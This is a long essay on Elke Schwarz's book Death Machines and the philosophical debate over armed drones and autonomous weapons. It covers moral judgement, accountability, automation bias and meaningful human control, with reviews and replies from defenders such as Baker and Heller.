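# Elke Schwarz's Death Machines and the moral vacancy thesis on algorithmic warfare

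## Drones, targeted killing and the case for ethical robots before 2018

*Death Machines* (2018), by Elke Schwarz, is a work of political theory about armed drones, autonomous weapons and the moral arguments about them. Schwarz argues that the usual ways of thinking about ethics in war already contain assumptions from biology and technology, and that these limit what anyone in the debate can ask. In her account, people come to ask how to kill well instead of whether to kill, and they lose the habit of moral judgement. *Book Review* (2018), from Drone Wars, a British group that monitors armed drones, describes one form of this shift, in which violence becomes a normal part of politics and people ask whether a new weapon is lawful rather than whether it is right.

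Moral vacancy is a convenient name for the resulting condition, in which killing goes on without anyone exercising moral judgement. The nearest term in Schwarz's own titles is "moral vacuums", from a 2018 article in the publication list of Queen Mary University of London. Schwarz was a lecturer there when the book came out and is now Professor of Political Theory. She is also vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to her profile at Tech Policy Press, so she takes part in the dispute over autonomous weapons as well as studying it. Much of that dispute concerns whether machines can follow the law and who is responsible when they fail. If Schwarz is right, killing could still go on without moral judgement even if a machine followed the law and someone was responsible for its failures, or if a human pulled the trigger.

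### What the human decides

An armed drone, or remotely piloted aircraft, carries weapons but no crew. Its operators fly it over a data link, often from another continent, watch its video and decide whether to fire. In a targeted killing, a state plans the death of a particular person who is not in its custody. States can do this without drones, but drones made it much easier because they can wait over a place for hours and put no pilot at risk. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, took up the subject as the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) warned that states that hunt suspected terrorists wherever they are may come to treat the whole world as one permanent battlefield.

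In a signature strike, analysts choose targets by patterns of behaviour, such as where people travel, whom they meet and what they carry, without knowing their names. The United States carried out such strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. A crew still fires the missile, but it acts on an inference that can be wrong, because a convoy of wedding guests can fit the same pattern.

With AI decision support, software helps choose the target and a person makes the final decision. In *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) described an early example, a fighter cockpit then in development. Its software would interpret radar and sensor data and show the pilot moving icons marked as friend or foe, with their threat level and likely path. The pilot would decide whether to shoot, but would rely on the icons to do so. Sparrow asked whether the pilot could still be held responsible for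 the result if an icon was wrong.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People still set its goals and activate it, which keeps them in what Heyns called the "wider loop". Some designs add a supervisor who can override the machine. Heyns doubted that this always gives the supervisor meaningful control, because the machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot access, which effectively leaves the human out of the loop. According to Heyns, no state had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy in 2013, although the US Navy's Phalanx gun already detected, tracked and engaged incoming missiles by itself.

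Public alarm about drones drew attention to the next step, autonomous weapons, as Sparrow observed in *Robots and Respect* (2016). The philosophical argument soon moved on to them.

### Robots as better soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggested that robots might behave more ethically in war than ordinary soldiers, whose conduct he thought poor. He drew on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office about soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who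 had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

That last figure is the basis for Arkin's explanation of how robots could behave better than soldiers. Engineers can build a robot without anger or fear. It has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it sees. It need not distort new information to fit its expectations, a failing that Arkin thought had contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988. It could carry better sensors, combine more sources of information before firing, and report the crimes of the soldiers beside it. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014), Arkin went further, arguing that if such machines came to follow the law better than people do, there might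 be a moral duty to use them.

The survey shows soldiers falling short but cannot show that a robot would do better, as Arkin acknowledged. His laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation, but he listed unsolved problems, including how to put the laws of war into a form a machine can reason with, how to tell fighters from civilians, and how to make clear who is responsible. He expected success only in narrow settings, and not soon. He supported a moratorium but thought the call for an outright ban premature.

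Heyns agreed with Arkin that robots do not act out of revenge or panic, and that they do not rape. But he noted that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Lawyers explain that rule with phrases such as "common sense" and "good faith", which are hard to program. Heyns added that even if each conflict killed fewer people, total deaths could still rise if states became more willing to fight because they would take no casualties of their own.

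Drawing on the historian Joanna Bourke, Arkin also wrote that crews who bomb Afghanistan from Nevada can lose the sense that the end product of their work is dead human beings, a concern that bears directly on Schwarz's theme. He proposed building the restraint into the machine, but did not discuss how this would affect the judgement of the crews or their commanders.

### Who answers for the dead

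Sparrow's objection would stand even if the robots performed well. He imagined an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. A human who did the same would be tried for a war crime, but it is unclear whom a court should try in this case. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He wrote that killing without such accountability treats the enemy like vermin.

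The programmers are hard to blame because they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, and because a system that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming the commanding officer seems more reasonable if the weapon is like artillery, whose users accept the risk that shells land astray. But if the machine really selects its own targets, the officer would be blamed for a decision the officer didn't make. The machine itself could be blamed only if it could be punished, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that people would find morally compelling. A robot with that capacity would be a kind of person, so sending it to die in place of soldiers would gain nothing morally.

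Sparrow compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear full responsibility. His argument applies only to machines in the same position. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were not yet in that position, and that a rule requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while. He did not expect the rule to last, because approval takes time, the radio link is easy to attack, and an enemy who does without both has the advantage.

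In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015) disputed the comparison between robots and children. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them kill, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for those killings. Simpson and Müller argued that anyone who gives a lethal task to an agent not competent to perform it is negligent, even if the agent is partly independent. The same principle applies to people who deploy partly autonomous robots.

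Simpson and Müller did find a different gap, one familiar from engineering. If a flood expected once in 300 years brings down a well-built bridge, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build for that flood. They call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level". A builder who falls short of it is to blame, and so is a commander who uses the system outside its limits. But if the required level is less than perfection, a robot might kill some civilians with no one at fault.

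The obvious objection to accepting imperfect robots, whose failures can kill civilians, is that one country spares its soldiers by shifting risk onto another country's civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with arithmetic, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, 40 of them can be expected to die.

- One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die.
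- Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Only 11 die, but a million people carry five times their old risk for the sake of the others.
- A further policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million. Ten die, and nobody is worse off than before.

Simpson and Müller agree that the policy with 11 deaths is objectionable, whatever its total, but they argue that robots resemble the policy with ten. The people freed of risk correspond to the soldiers of the country that deploys the robots, and those whose risk halves correspond to the civilians on the other side. Under the slogan "Regulate; don't ban," Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions: those civilians' risk of unjust death must be lower from a force that includes robots than from an all-human force, and it must be as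 low as technology allows.

This is a strong reply to Sparrow, and unlike Arkin's argument as Simpson and Müller read it, it does not rest on a simple count of lives. It is also conditional, since they call the relation between r₁ and r₂ a "deep and difficult question" and do not try to settle it. And r₁ takes the war as given. For a civilian whose country would have stayed at peace if robots had not made attack so easy, the right comparison is with no war at all. Simpson and Müller concede that this worry is serious and leave it open. Even with these questions open, their argument turns a question about killing into a specification that an engineer can meet.

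### Death by algorithm

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) argued that machines should not decide whom to kill, even if they met every such specification or saved lives overall. He separated "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" and based his answer to the second question on the view that a decision to kill requires someone to consider the case at hand. Whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon decides in advance, about people in the abstract. Heyns compared this with the mandatory death penalty, which is widely seen as a violation of the right to life because it sentences people by category before any judge has considered their individual cases.

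Heyns argued that an autonomous weapon treats the person under attack as an object to clear away and leaves them no one to appeal to. He knew that targets in modern war seldom have a real chance to appeal to anyone, so he based the argument on hope and on the occasions when a human being declines to do what the law permits. In December 1943, for example, the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a crippled American bomber to safety instead of shooting it down. A weapon that uses all the force the law allows could not show such restraint. Heyns added that the side using such weapons also damages its own dignity, because its people give up the chance to make a moral choice and answer for it. In 2013 he had already warned of a "vacuum of moral responsibility".

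Simpson and Müller expected the horror of death by robot to fade, because shoppers had got used to self-checkout tills and soldiers to artillery, and because convention strongly influences what counts as disrespect. They may well be right about the psychology. But to answer Heyns, they would also need to show that the horror was never a response to something wrong in the act, and people could get used to such killing even if it were wrong.

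Heyns would permit weapons under "meaningful human control", where people remain the real decision-makers. His test is limited because it allows drone strikes with an attentive crew and, on the face of it, signature strikes, where Schwarz already saw problems.

### Life as the business of politics

Schwarz draws her reasons from two thinkers who wrote before armed drones existed. In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished political action from the labour that keeps bodies alive. In political action, people who differ from one another speak, start things whose outcome nobody can foresee, and answer for them. Feeding a population and keeping it healthy is necessary, but it is a matter for administration, where experts look for the correct solution. Arendt feared that in modern societies administration was crowding out politics.

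In the 1970s, the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault used the word biopolitics for a form of power whose main aim is to manage and protect the biological life of a population. Officials count births, deaths and illnesses, establish what is normal, and intervene to change the rates. Kings had shown their power by taking life, but modern states justify theirs as care for life. They can justify killing in the same terms, as the removal of a danger to the population.

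In her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The biopolitical condition*, Schwarz (2013) brought Arendt into a discussion that Foucault had dominated. Other scholars had used Arendt to study modern violence, but Schwarz thought that nobody had systematically worked out Arendt's account of life-politics. She found a double movement in it, in which politics and technology take hold of *zoe* (bare biological life) and politics in turn comes to be about little else. She used this account to criticise the ethical justifications for technological killing in counter-terrorism. She argued that an ethics shaped by the management of life hides the possibility of ethics as a demand that arises afresh each time and that someone must take responsibility for.

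Death Machines bases its argument on interpreting texts, so it cannot establish whether drone crews or the officials above them have stopped judging. Arkin and Sparrow had already published work asking whether a machine could follow the rules and who was to blame when it broke them. Schwarz changed the question to how people had come to regard following rules as the whole of ethics, and what that had done to their ability to judge a killing.

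## The argument of Death Machines, 2018

Death Machines turns to weapons late. The reading of Arendt takes up more than half the book, by Emil Archambault's estimate in a review for *International Affairs* (2019). It is this long because Schwarz argues that the case for drones rests on a view of politics much older than drones. Her argument has six steps.

1. Politics becomes the management of life and risk (chapters 1 to 3). Here Schwarz builds on Arendt's fear that administration was crowding out politics. Real politics is uncertain and risky, and a government that aims above all to keep its population alive has reason to reduce both the uncertainty and the risk. Schwarz's phrase for the result, which Archambault quotes, is "the biopolitical anti-politics of modernity".
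2. Violence becomes a procedure for removing threats (chapter 4, "Procedural violence"). People who stop dealing with their conflicts through politics still have the conflicts, and force fills the gap. Since the risk never falls to zero, there is always someone else to remove, and campaigns of targeted killing go on with no end in view.
3. Ethics becomes a code (chapter 5, "Ethics as technics"). Acting ethically comes to mean carrying out the rules correctly, whatever the results. Military programs estimate casualties and calculate acceptable levels of risk. In an autonomous weapon, ethics is literally code, a series of commands that a machine executes.
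4. People defer to the machine (chapter 6, "All hail our robot overlords"). Technology has made human bodies and habits measurable, and by its measures people do badly. A drone does not tire, and its software handles more data than any analyst could. Arkin's case for robots without anger or fear relies on the same comparison. People come to trust the machine's abilities above their own, and signature strikes are Schwarz's prime example, according to Joanna Frew, who wrote the Drone Wars review.
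5. Medical language makes the drone look like an ethical instrument (chapter 7, "Prescription drones"). If society is a body and terrorism a cancer, killing is surgery, and the most precise tool is the most ethical one.
6. The question is no longer whether to kill but how to kill better. No chapter has this as its title. Archambault cites page 177 for it, and from the same page Frew quotes Schwarz asking what allows people to present a tool for surveillance and killing as "an inherently ethical instrument".

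These steps do not logically entail one another. Many states count births, vaccinate children and manage risk without hunting people with drones, so something besides biopolitics has to explain why some do. The argument is more plausible as an account of how states justify killing. When such a state kills, it will tend to defend the killing as protection of life, and its critics will tend to argue about how well it protects life.

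### Strikes as treatment

Schwarz had worked out the medical part of the argument three years earlier in *Prescription drones*, an article in the journal Security Dialogue. Schwarz (2015) argued that describing drones as surgical and wise instruments "adiaphorizes" targeted killing, meaning that it leads people to treat the killing as morally neutral. The term comes from the Greek *adiaphora*, matters of indifference, and the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman had used it to describe how modern organisations exempt their members' acts from moral judgement.

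Schwarz argues that people conflate a technology, the drone, with a practice, targeted killing. Precision belongs to the technology. A missile is precise if it lands close to where the crew aimed it, but its accuracy has no bearing on whether the person standing there ought to die. Once people speak of "drone strikes" as a single thing that is precise and therefore humane, they begin to count the missile's accuracy in favour of the policy.

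The medical metaphor helps to join the two. Frew lists phrases that Schwarz collected from an earlier US administration, among them "rooting out the cancer of terror" and "curing Afghanistan". In a 2012 speech John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, praised the "surgical precision" of drones and compared a member of al-Qaida to a tumour. *Remote operations*, a post on the war and geography blog Geographical Imaginations, also describes talk of "surgical strikes" against the "cancer" of insurgency as a way to legitimise military violence. Schwarz adds that the metaphor gives experts authority over strikes. Patients do not usually argue with a surgeon about where to cut, and if a strike is a prescription, the public has no obvious standing to object to it.

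The quotations show how officials defended the strikes in public. They are weaker evidence of how those officials reached their decisions in private, and whether they agonised over them. The medical metaphor could also be used to criticise the strikes. Medicine has strict rules about consent, misdiagnosis and harm to the patient, so someone who took the comparison seriously would question a strike based on a pattern of movement. Schwarz could answer that the metaphor excludes such questions from the start, because it treats the body politic as the patient and the person targeted as the disease, whose consent is not needed.

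### One strike, assessed twice

Signature strikes extend targeted killing to entire groups, according to Rudolf's *Killing by Drones* (2014). In a hypothetical strike, a drone watches a walled compound for three weeks. Men arrive after dark, some of them with rifles, and leave together before dawn. Nobody knows their names, but analysts associate the pattern with insurgents, and the crew fires. Six people die, and officials later classify five as fighters and one as a civilian.

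Judged by the number of deaths, the drone strike went fairly well. If planners had expected a bomb from a jet to kill four civilians, the drone spared three of them by killing only one. The result looks even better if the five fighters were planning an attack.

A critic could dispute the official figures, because the officials classify five of the dead as fighters based on the same pattern that led the crew to fire. If the pattern misled the crew, the count will be wrong too. *Killer Drones, Legal Ethics, and the Inconvenient Referent*, an essay on the official statistics for "collateral damage", treats the findings of civil rights groups and independent organisations as more credible than the US government's. Schwarz's objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers.

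Archambault gives Schwarz's list, from page 198, of harms left out of an assessment that counts only what is easy to calculate: psychological injury, wounds that do not kill, lost limbs, the destruction of symbolic property and the damage that drones overhead do to social life. In the imagined village, a girl in the next house loses a leg and the blast brings down the wall of a shrine. The drone had been circling for three weeks before the strike, and it is still there the week after. Because the analysts work from patterns, the neighbours have good reason to avoid doing anything that might look like one. They stop meeting in the evenings, and fewer of them go to funerals.

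Geographical Imaginations' *Losing sight* describes something like this in the aftermath of a strike on a pickup truck loaded with villagers and 17 bags of flour. Most people in the area knew to stay away from the wreck because the drones often attacked again. At first only five people worked to separate the bodies, which included those of the mother, father, grandmother and little brother of a survivor called Aisha. A casualty count would include Aisha's family but would not record that neighbours had learned not to help.

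A defender of counting could reply that the count should include more kinds of harm. Health economists already place lost limbs and depression on one scale with deaths, and the legal rule on proportionality requires commanders to weigh injury to civilians and damage to civilian property. A longer list would cover the leg and the shrine, and perhaps some of the fear. If Schwarz objected only to omissions, she would be asking for a more complete count.

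Her later work gives a further reason. *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021) takes from the philosopher Günther Anders the idea that computing machines can process only what can be turned into data, so the devastation of a country has to appear as a profit or a loss. *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) argues that those who decide to kill must "wrestle with the weight of responsibility", which no figure can replace. Even if the longer list still supports the strike, someone must judge that it is right to kill six people whose names nobody knows, and be ready to answer for it. This is a better argument than the one from omissions, but it gives no reason to stop counting, because an officer who declined to estimate civilian harm and relied on conscience alone would be more dangerous to the village.

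### What the theorist starts from

Schwarz also applied the book's argument to just war theorists, philosophers who ask when a war is justified and whom soldiers may harm in it. Many treat the second question as one of liability, meaning whether a person has done something that removes the usual protection against attack. In *Technology and moral vacuums in just war theorising*, Schwarz (2018) argues that technology sets the terms of this reasoning and that theorists often overlook its influence. The result, she argues, is "undue deference to technological authority", which reduces combatants, civilians and whole situations to data points.

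The imagined strike shows how this might work. A theorist who uses it as a case starts with five fighters and one civilian, and asks whether the deaths of the five justify the death of the one. But sensors and analysts had already sorted the six people into those two classes. That sorting was a morally important decision, but no one treated it as one, since the analysts regarded it as technical work and the theorist regards it as a fact of the case. This is a fair reading of "moral vacuum".

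The trolley problem, devised by the philosopher Philippa Foot, has a similar shape. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Schwarz points out that philosophers have since written many versions with different equipment, such as a lever or a tractor, and ask each time whether the killing is now justified, but almost never how the equipment came to define the choice. She sees the same form in military calculations of permissible civilian harm. She also concedes that Foot never meant the problem to be used as a formula. The concession matters because philosophers simplify a case to test a principle, much as a physicist ignores friction. This becomes deference only when someone applies the simplified case to a real village and forgets what was left out.

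In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, Schwarz considers why people in the field would defer. She starts from the view that a technology is never only a tool. A landline telephone and a smartphone both carry calls, but the smartphone has changed what people attend to and what they expect of one another. She suggests that weapons systems change their users in comparable ways.

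She then follows the roboticist Noel Sharkey in distinguishing slow, deliberate reasoning from the fast, automatic kind that people use for routine tasks. People reasoning automatically set doubt aside and ignore missing evidence, and they easily fall into this when dealing with computers. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the resulting habit of accepting a machine's answer without enough checking. The data make the problem worse. Software can learn to label a chair or a cat quite reliably, but friendship and enmity are harder, and an analyst might badly need to know whether the men at a compound are comrades or relatives. Software also can't detect anything that nobody has turned into data.

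The phrase "moral vacancy" does not appear in that post, the 2025 essay, the abstracts of the two articles, the passages of the book that Archambault and Frew quote, or any title listed by Queen Mary University of London. "Vacuum" is therefore the safer word to attribute to Schwarz. "Vacancy" also has a slightly different sense, because it suggests an empty position that could be filled by putting a person back in charge of the weapon, whereas Schwarz objects that the person in charge may already be reasoning like the machine.

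### Two reviews

Archambault admired the book but found it frustrating. He thought its critique of modern politics could have stood alone, and that its treatment of weapons was weaker. The discussion of weapons comes late and gives few specifics. It also moves between remotely piloted drones, robots working alongside soldiers and fully autonomous weapons, and says little about how armed forces use any of them.

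Archambault also finds a defence of the book's generality in its own argument. Schwarz thinks that anyone who works out a separate ethics for each type of weapon has already accepted the outlook she rejects, in which people are specimens of biological life to be secured and managed. On this view, carefully ranking drones above autonomous weapons would be another way of helping people kill better. Archambault concludes that Schwarz remains true to her guiding argument by staying general.

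The defence works against a reader who wanted the book to say which weapons are acceptable. It works much less well for her claim that people defer to machines, because that claim is about behaviour and depends on details. A drone crew may watch one man for hours and can argue about what they see, while the supervisor of an automatic gun may have a few seconds. If both have stopped judging, they have probably stopped for different reasons, and a remedy for one might not help the other. Describing such differences does not mean approving of the weapons. Schwarz showed this herself a month after the book came out, when she discussed ship-defence systems such as Phalanx and SeaRAM in an ICRC post. These systems detect and respond within seconds, and she asked what that leaves for the operator to do.

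Taken too far, the defence would also make the thesis untestable, because if every close study of a weapon is a symptom of the condition, no study could show that the condition is absent.

Frew, who works on drones, found the book dense but essential. She treated Arendt's question "what are we doing?" as central to it. She expected supporters of precision weapons to reply that war is inevitable and that the humane course is to fight it as ethically as possible, and she thought Schwarz had set out to question exactly that reply. She is right that the reply depends mostly on the word "inevitable", because if the killing will happen anyway, only the method is left to discuss.

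But Frew also repeats Schwarz's observation that armed drones have not stemmed violence, and offers it as a reason to take the book seriously. Supporting this claim about results would require comparing the violence that followed the strikes with what would have happened without them. Schwarz is suspicious of this kind of calculation, so she cannot easily rely on the observation, even if it is correct.

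Neither review tests the claim that a change has taken place. To say that people no longer ask whether to kill implies that they once asked it more often. Yet the planners who bombed German and Japanese cities in the 1940s had no drones, and they put great effort into burning cities efficiently. Schwarz can correctly reply that biopolitics is older than those raids. But then drones have continued a well-established habit, and Schwarz would need to contrast them with some earlier practice of war.

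### Ethics beyond technics

Schwarz devotes the closing chapter to "an ethics beyond technics". She had sketched this alternative in her doctoral thesis and returned to it at more length in 2025. There she describes ethics as an open-ended, deliberative practice between people, based on their vulnerability to one another and their mutual trust. Rules still have a place, but following them is not enough to fulfil one's ethical duty. She cites Arendt's remark that people grow more attached to having rules than to what the rules contain, which would help to explain how a society can swap one code for another so easily. In her view, the founders of just war thinking wanted people to consider each situation carefully and never meant their principles as a checklist.

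In practice this would mean asking more of the people involved in a killing. Schwarz wants them to form the habit of seeing human beings where the interface shows objects, to live with a moral difficulty that has no solution, and to favour the most restrictive view of when violence is allowed.

None of this tells the officer watching the compound what to do, and Schwarz would probably say that no theory should. A harder problem is that rules also protect people from bad judgement. The soldiers in Arkin's survey who would not report a comrade for killing an innocent person had enough discretion, and a civilian in their path might well prefer that they followed a checklist. An open-ended ethics needs people with good judgement, and armies have to work with the people they have. One of Schwarz's conditions is at least easy to check, because it concerns time. She holds that the speed of AI is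 "utterly incompatible" with ethical deliberation. By that standard, an officer who approves targets as fast as software can propose them is not exercising moral judgement, even if every target turns out to be lawful.

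## The dispute with defenders of autonomous weapons, 2019 to 2025

In Death Machines, Schwarz claimed that people defer to machines and lose the habit of judging, but she said little about how this happens. She proposed some mechanisms in later articles. Mechanisms are easier to check than a diagnosis of a whole culture, because researchers can look for them in a particular control room.

### How judgement might waste away

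Schwarz took the idea of moral atrophy from Günther Anders and applied it to artificial intelligence in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019). Anders thought that modern people suffer from "Promethean shame", embarrassment at being worse than the things they make. Engineers can repair and improve a machine, but people are born with limited abilities and then decay. People who judge themselves by the machine's standard always fall short, so they are tempted to hand over whatever they find hard, including decisions about right and wrong. As early as 1956, Anders called computers that took over such decisions "electronic conscience automatons".

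Two years after that article, Schwarz described the person this produces as a de-skilled moral agent, who judges badly for lack of practice. She borrows the phrase "ethical muscle memory" from David Whetham, who writes on military ethics education. People find it easier to do the right thing if they have already worked through a similar situation, and an operator whose software picks the targets gets less of that practice. Operators may also learn from the screen to act. Phone owners learn to expect the red badge on a messaging app and respond to it, and Schwarz suspects that military interfaces work in a similar way.

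Her main example is Arkin's "ethical governor", a proposed program that checks a planned strike against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It shows the operator whether it permits the strike, and two operators together can override its decision. Schwarz objects that the program could not detect that the system had mistaken a soldier laying down his weapons for a legitimate target, or that someone had set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high.

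The evidence for de-skilling is indirect. Schwarz concedes that most studies of how interfaces shape behaviour concern commercial products, and that there is too little research on military ones. If the software de-skills operators, they should judge worse after years of using it than they did at the start, or worse than colleagues who worked without it. She reports no comparison of either kind.

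Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, also from 2021, asks what an operator would need to be morally in control of an attack. Schwarz takes her conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The operator must see herself as a moral agent, know enough to foresee the likely outcomes, and reach the decision by her own reasoning, free of duress or undue influence. Automation bias weakens the third condition, and the software's opacity weakens the second. An operator who gets a doubtful order from a commander may know something about that commander's training and prejudices, and so has grounds to challenge it. She usually has no such knowledge of a neural network. Schwarz mentions one that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to detect snow in the background. Frequent updates make the software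 even harder to understand, and when it works in fractions of a second, the operator has no time to use what she knows.

Schwarz is "doubtful" that people can keep enough control to make morally meaningful decisions. She still wants meaningful human control as a legal safeguard, because it guarantees at least some human involvement. But she sees a paradox in using machines to reduce the moral risk of killing, because people may lose the skills that would let them notice when the machines go wrong.

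### Killing without anger

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Schwarz and Neil Renic, an ethicist of war, shifted the argument from the operator to history. Arkin had popularized the hope that a robot without anger would behave better than a soldier. They replied that some of the worst killing in modern history was carried out without anger.

They call the danger "intensified systematisation", meaning killing in which calculation, classification and efficient elimination come before everything else. They do not object to systems as such, since armies have always needed them and the laws of war are themselves a system.

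Intensified systematisation first degrades the people it targets. It sorts them into categories, and someone placed in the wrong one has little chance to correct the mistake. In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot, measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared out women and children. In the SS camps, prisoners wore coloured triangles for categories such as political prisoners, Jehovah's Witnesses and Jews. In Vietnam, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, measured progress by the body count, which gave troops a reason to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz argue that an AI weapon goes further, because it calculates the probability that a person is a threat from scattered data, and the person cannot find out which data counted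 against them.

The article argues that the killers are degraded too. It relies on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how moral restraints on violence weaken, and applies the three processes he identified to machines.

- **Authorisation:** people set aside their own standards when a legitimate authority orders or approves the violence. With an autonomous weapon, the machine's reputation for being neutral and superior can play the part of the authority, whatever the operator's rank.
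- **Routinisation:** the work becomes a string of small tasks, with few moments at which anyone has to ask whether it is right. Some people write the code, others set the parameters, and an operator watches a screen.
- **Dehumanisation:** the victims lose their standing as persons, and the killers lose something as well, because they stop acting on their own values. An intelligence source said that analysts in the US drone programme called the man they were following a "selector" and did not use his name.

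These cases answer Arkin, because if cold procedure can produce atrocities, removing anger leaves another cause in place. But they cannot show that autonomous weapons will have the same effect, or how much a machine would add, because people did all of this without such weapons. Renic and Schwarz also picked cases that went badly. A fair test would include systems that restrained killing, such as lists of hospitals that pilots must not bomb. In Vietnam, much of the harm came from the goal that McNamara set, and a different goal might have avoided that harm even with the same computers.

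The article qualifies some of its claims. It denies any moral equivalence with genocide and says only that the conditions "might facilitate" wrongdoing. A note adds that dehumanisation in the drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, while many accounts stress how intimate and distressing the strikes were for crews. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that operators are the ones who become de-skilled and lose touch. Barack Obama's remark that the machinery of drone killing was "becoming too easy" is also difficult for the argument, because he made it while explaining why he had imposed reforms, so someone near the top of the system had noticed the problem and judged it.

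### The weapon decides nothing

In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), Deane Baker, a military ethicist at UNSW Canberra, compares autonomous weapons with mercenaries and with animals trained for war. He accepts that the weapons raise serious problems of reliability, control, accountability and dignity, but argues that even together these problems do not justify a ban.

Baker's central claim is that an autonomous weapon only carries out what a person intends. He holds that someone controls a thing if they intend it to behave in a certain way and can make it do so. A commander who releases a well-tested autonomous weapon meets both conditions. In Baker's view, the commander has therefore not "ceded" the decision to kill, because the machine has not made one. He also thinks it does not matter that the commander cannot name the targets in advance, since gunners who return fire at an enemy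 battery also hit people and vehicles they know nothing about. An autonomous weapon could be more specific than a barrage, because the commander can add conditions about what it may attack.

Renic and Schwarz call such observations "true but incomplete". Engineers have to train an AI weapon as well as program it, and the training determines much of what it will treat as a target. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to fire at anything that matches a stored image with a probability above 95 per cent. The training data would largely determine what counts as a match, even though the commander chose the rule.

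Baker seems right about who is responsible, and Schwarz can agree. She worries that the responsible person may not have judged anything. A commander can sincerely intend to destroy the armoured vehicles in a valley without ever considering that one of them might be carrying the wounded.

### Heller against the human soldier

Kevin Jon Heller made the fullest case for the defenders in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller is a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen and advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. He argues that critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps anger under control, and that no such soldier exists.

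He starts with objections that would hold however well the weapons performed. He says these condemn far too much, because if killing a nameless person at a distance is wrong in itself, then most modern warfare is wrong too. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Soldiers use barrage fire to fill an area without aiming at anyone in particular, and the crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below.

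Heller then turns to the law and disputes the critics' claim that telling a fighter from a civilian means reading intentions, which only a human being can do. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep, he argues, and recognising a uniform requires only sight. He admits that some cases do need judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns, but he thinks people are bad at it. They stereotype, are overconfident and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Lack of sleep and fear make this worse, and training does little to help. Compassion sometimes restrains a soldier, but Heller holds that the law does not require it and that anger and stress do more harm than compassion does good. Renic and Schwarz's own article gives him some support in a note, which reports that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces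 in Afghanistan.

Heller argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon once it can comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers in a given kind of fight. If the weapon would also spare civilians, he thinks the duty to take "constant care" requires the state to use it. He proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which people check the weapon itself rather than each attack. The objection he finds most persuasive is that wars with fewer casualties are easier to start, though he adds that this applies to most weapons of the past century.

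The argument from precedent works well against someone who accepts drones and objects only to robots, but poorly against Schwarz, who objected to drones first. Heller repeats stories of drone operators who compared killing to a video game as evidence that people often feel no burden when they kill. He infers that little would be lost if a machine took over. Schwarz could cite the same stories as evidence that remote killing had already weakened judgement, though she and Renic did not make this argument when they answered him.

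### The symposium on Heller's article

The Harvard National Security Journal followed Heller's article with an online symposium. Schwarz and Renic say that no critic they know of thinks soldiers are mostly good. They worry that a machine takes over a role that rested on human judgement. A soldier who fires at a suspected position may not know who is there, but still understands what it means to kill someone. They argue that IHL was made for flawed people who have that understanding, so comparing people's and machines' scores on the same tasks "makes no sense" and turns war into an engineering problem.

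Schwarz and Renic also attack Heller's evidence. His figure of nearly 95 per cent for weapon detection comes from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. Another, 94.78 per cent, comes from a company that sorts pictures of consumer goods. Neither is much evidence of how a system would perform on a battlefield, where the weather is bad and the enemy is hiding. Schwarz and Renic think autonomous weapons could make war more violent, and they call the belief that the machines will one day outperform people morally "an article of faith". They accept that some of the technical faults will probably shrink as the technology improves, so this part of their case may not last.

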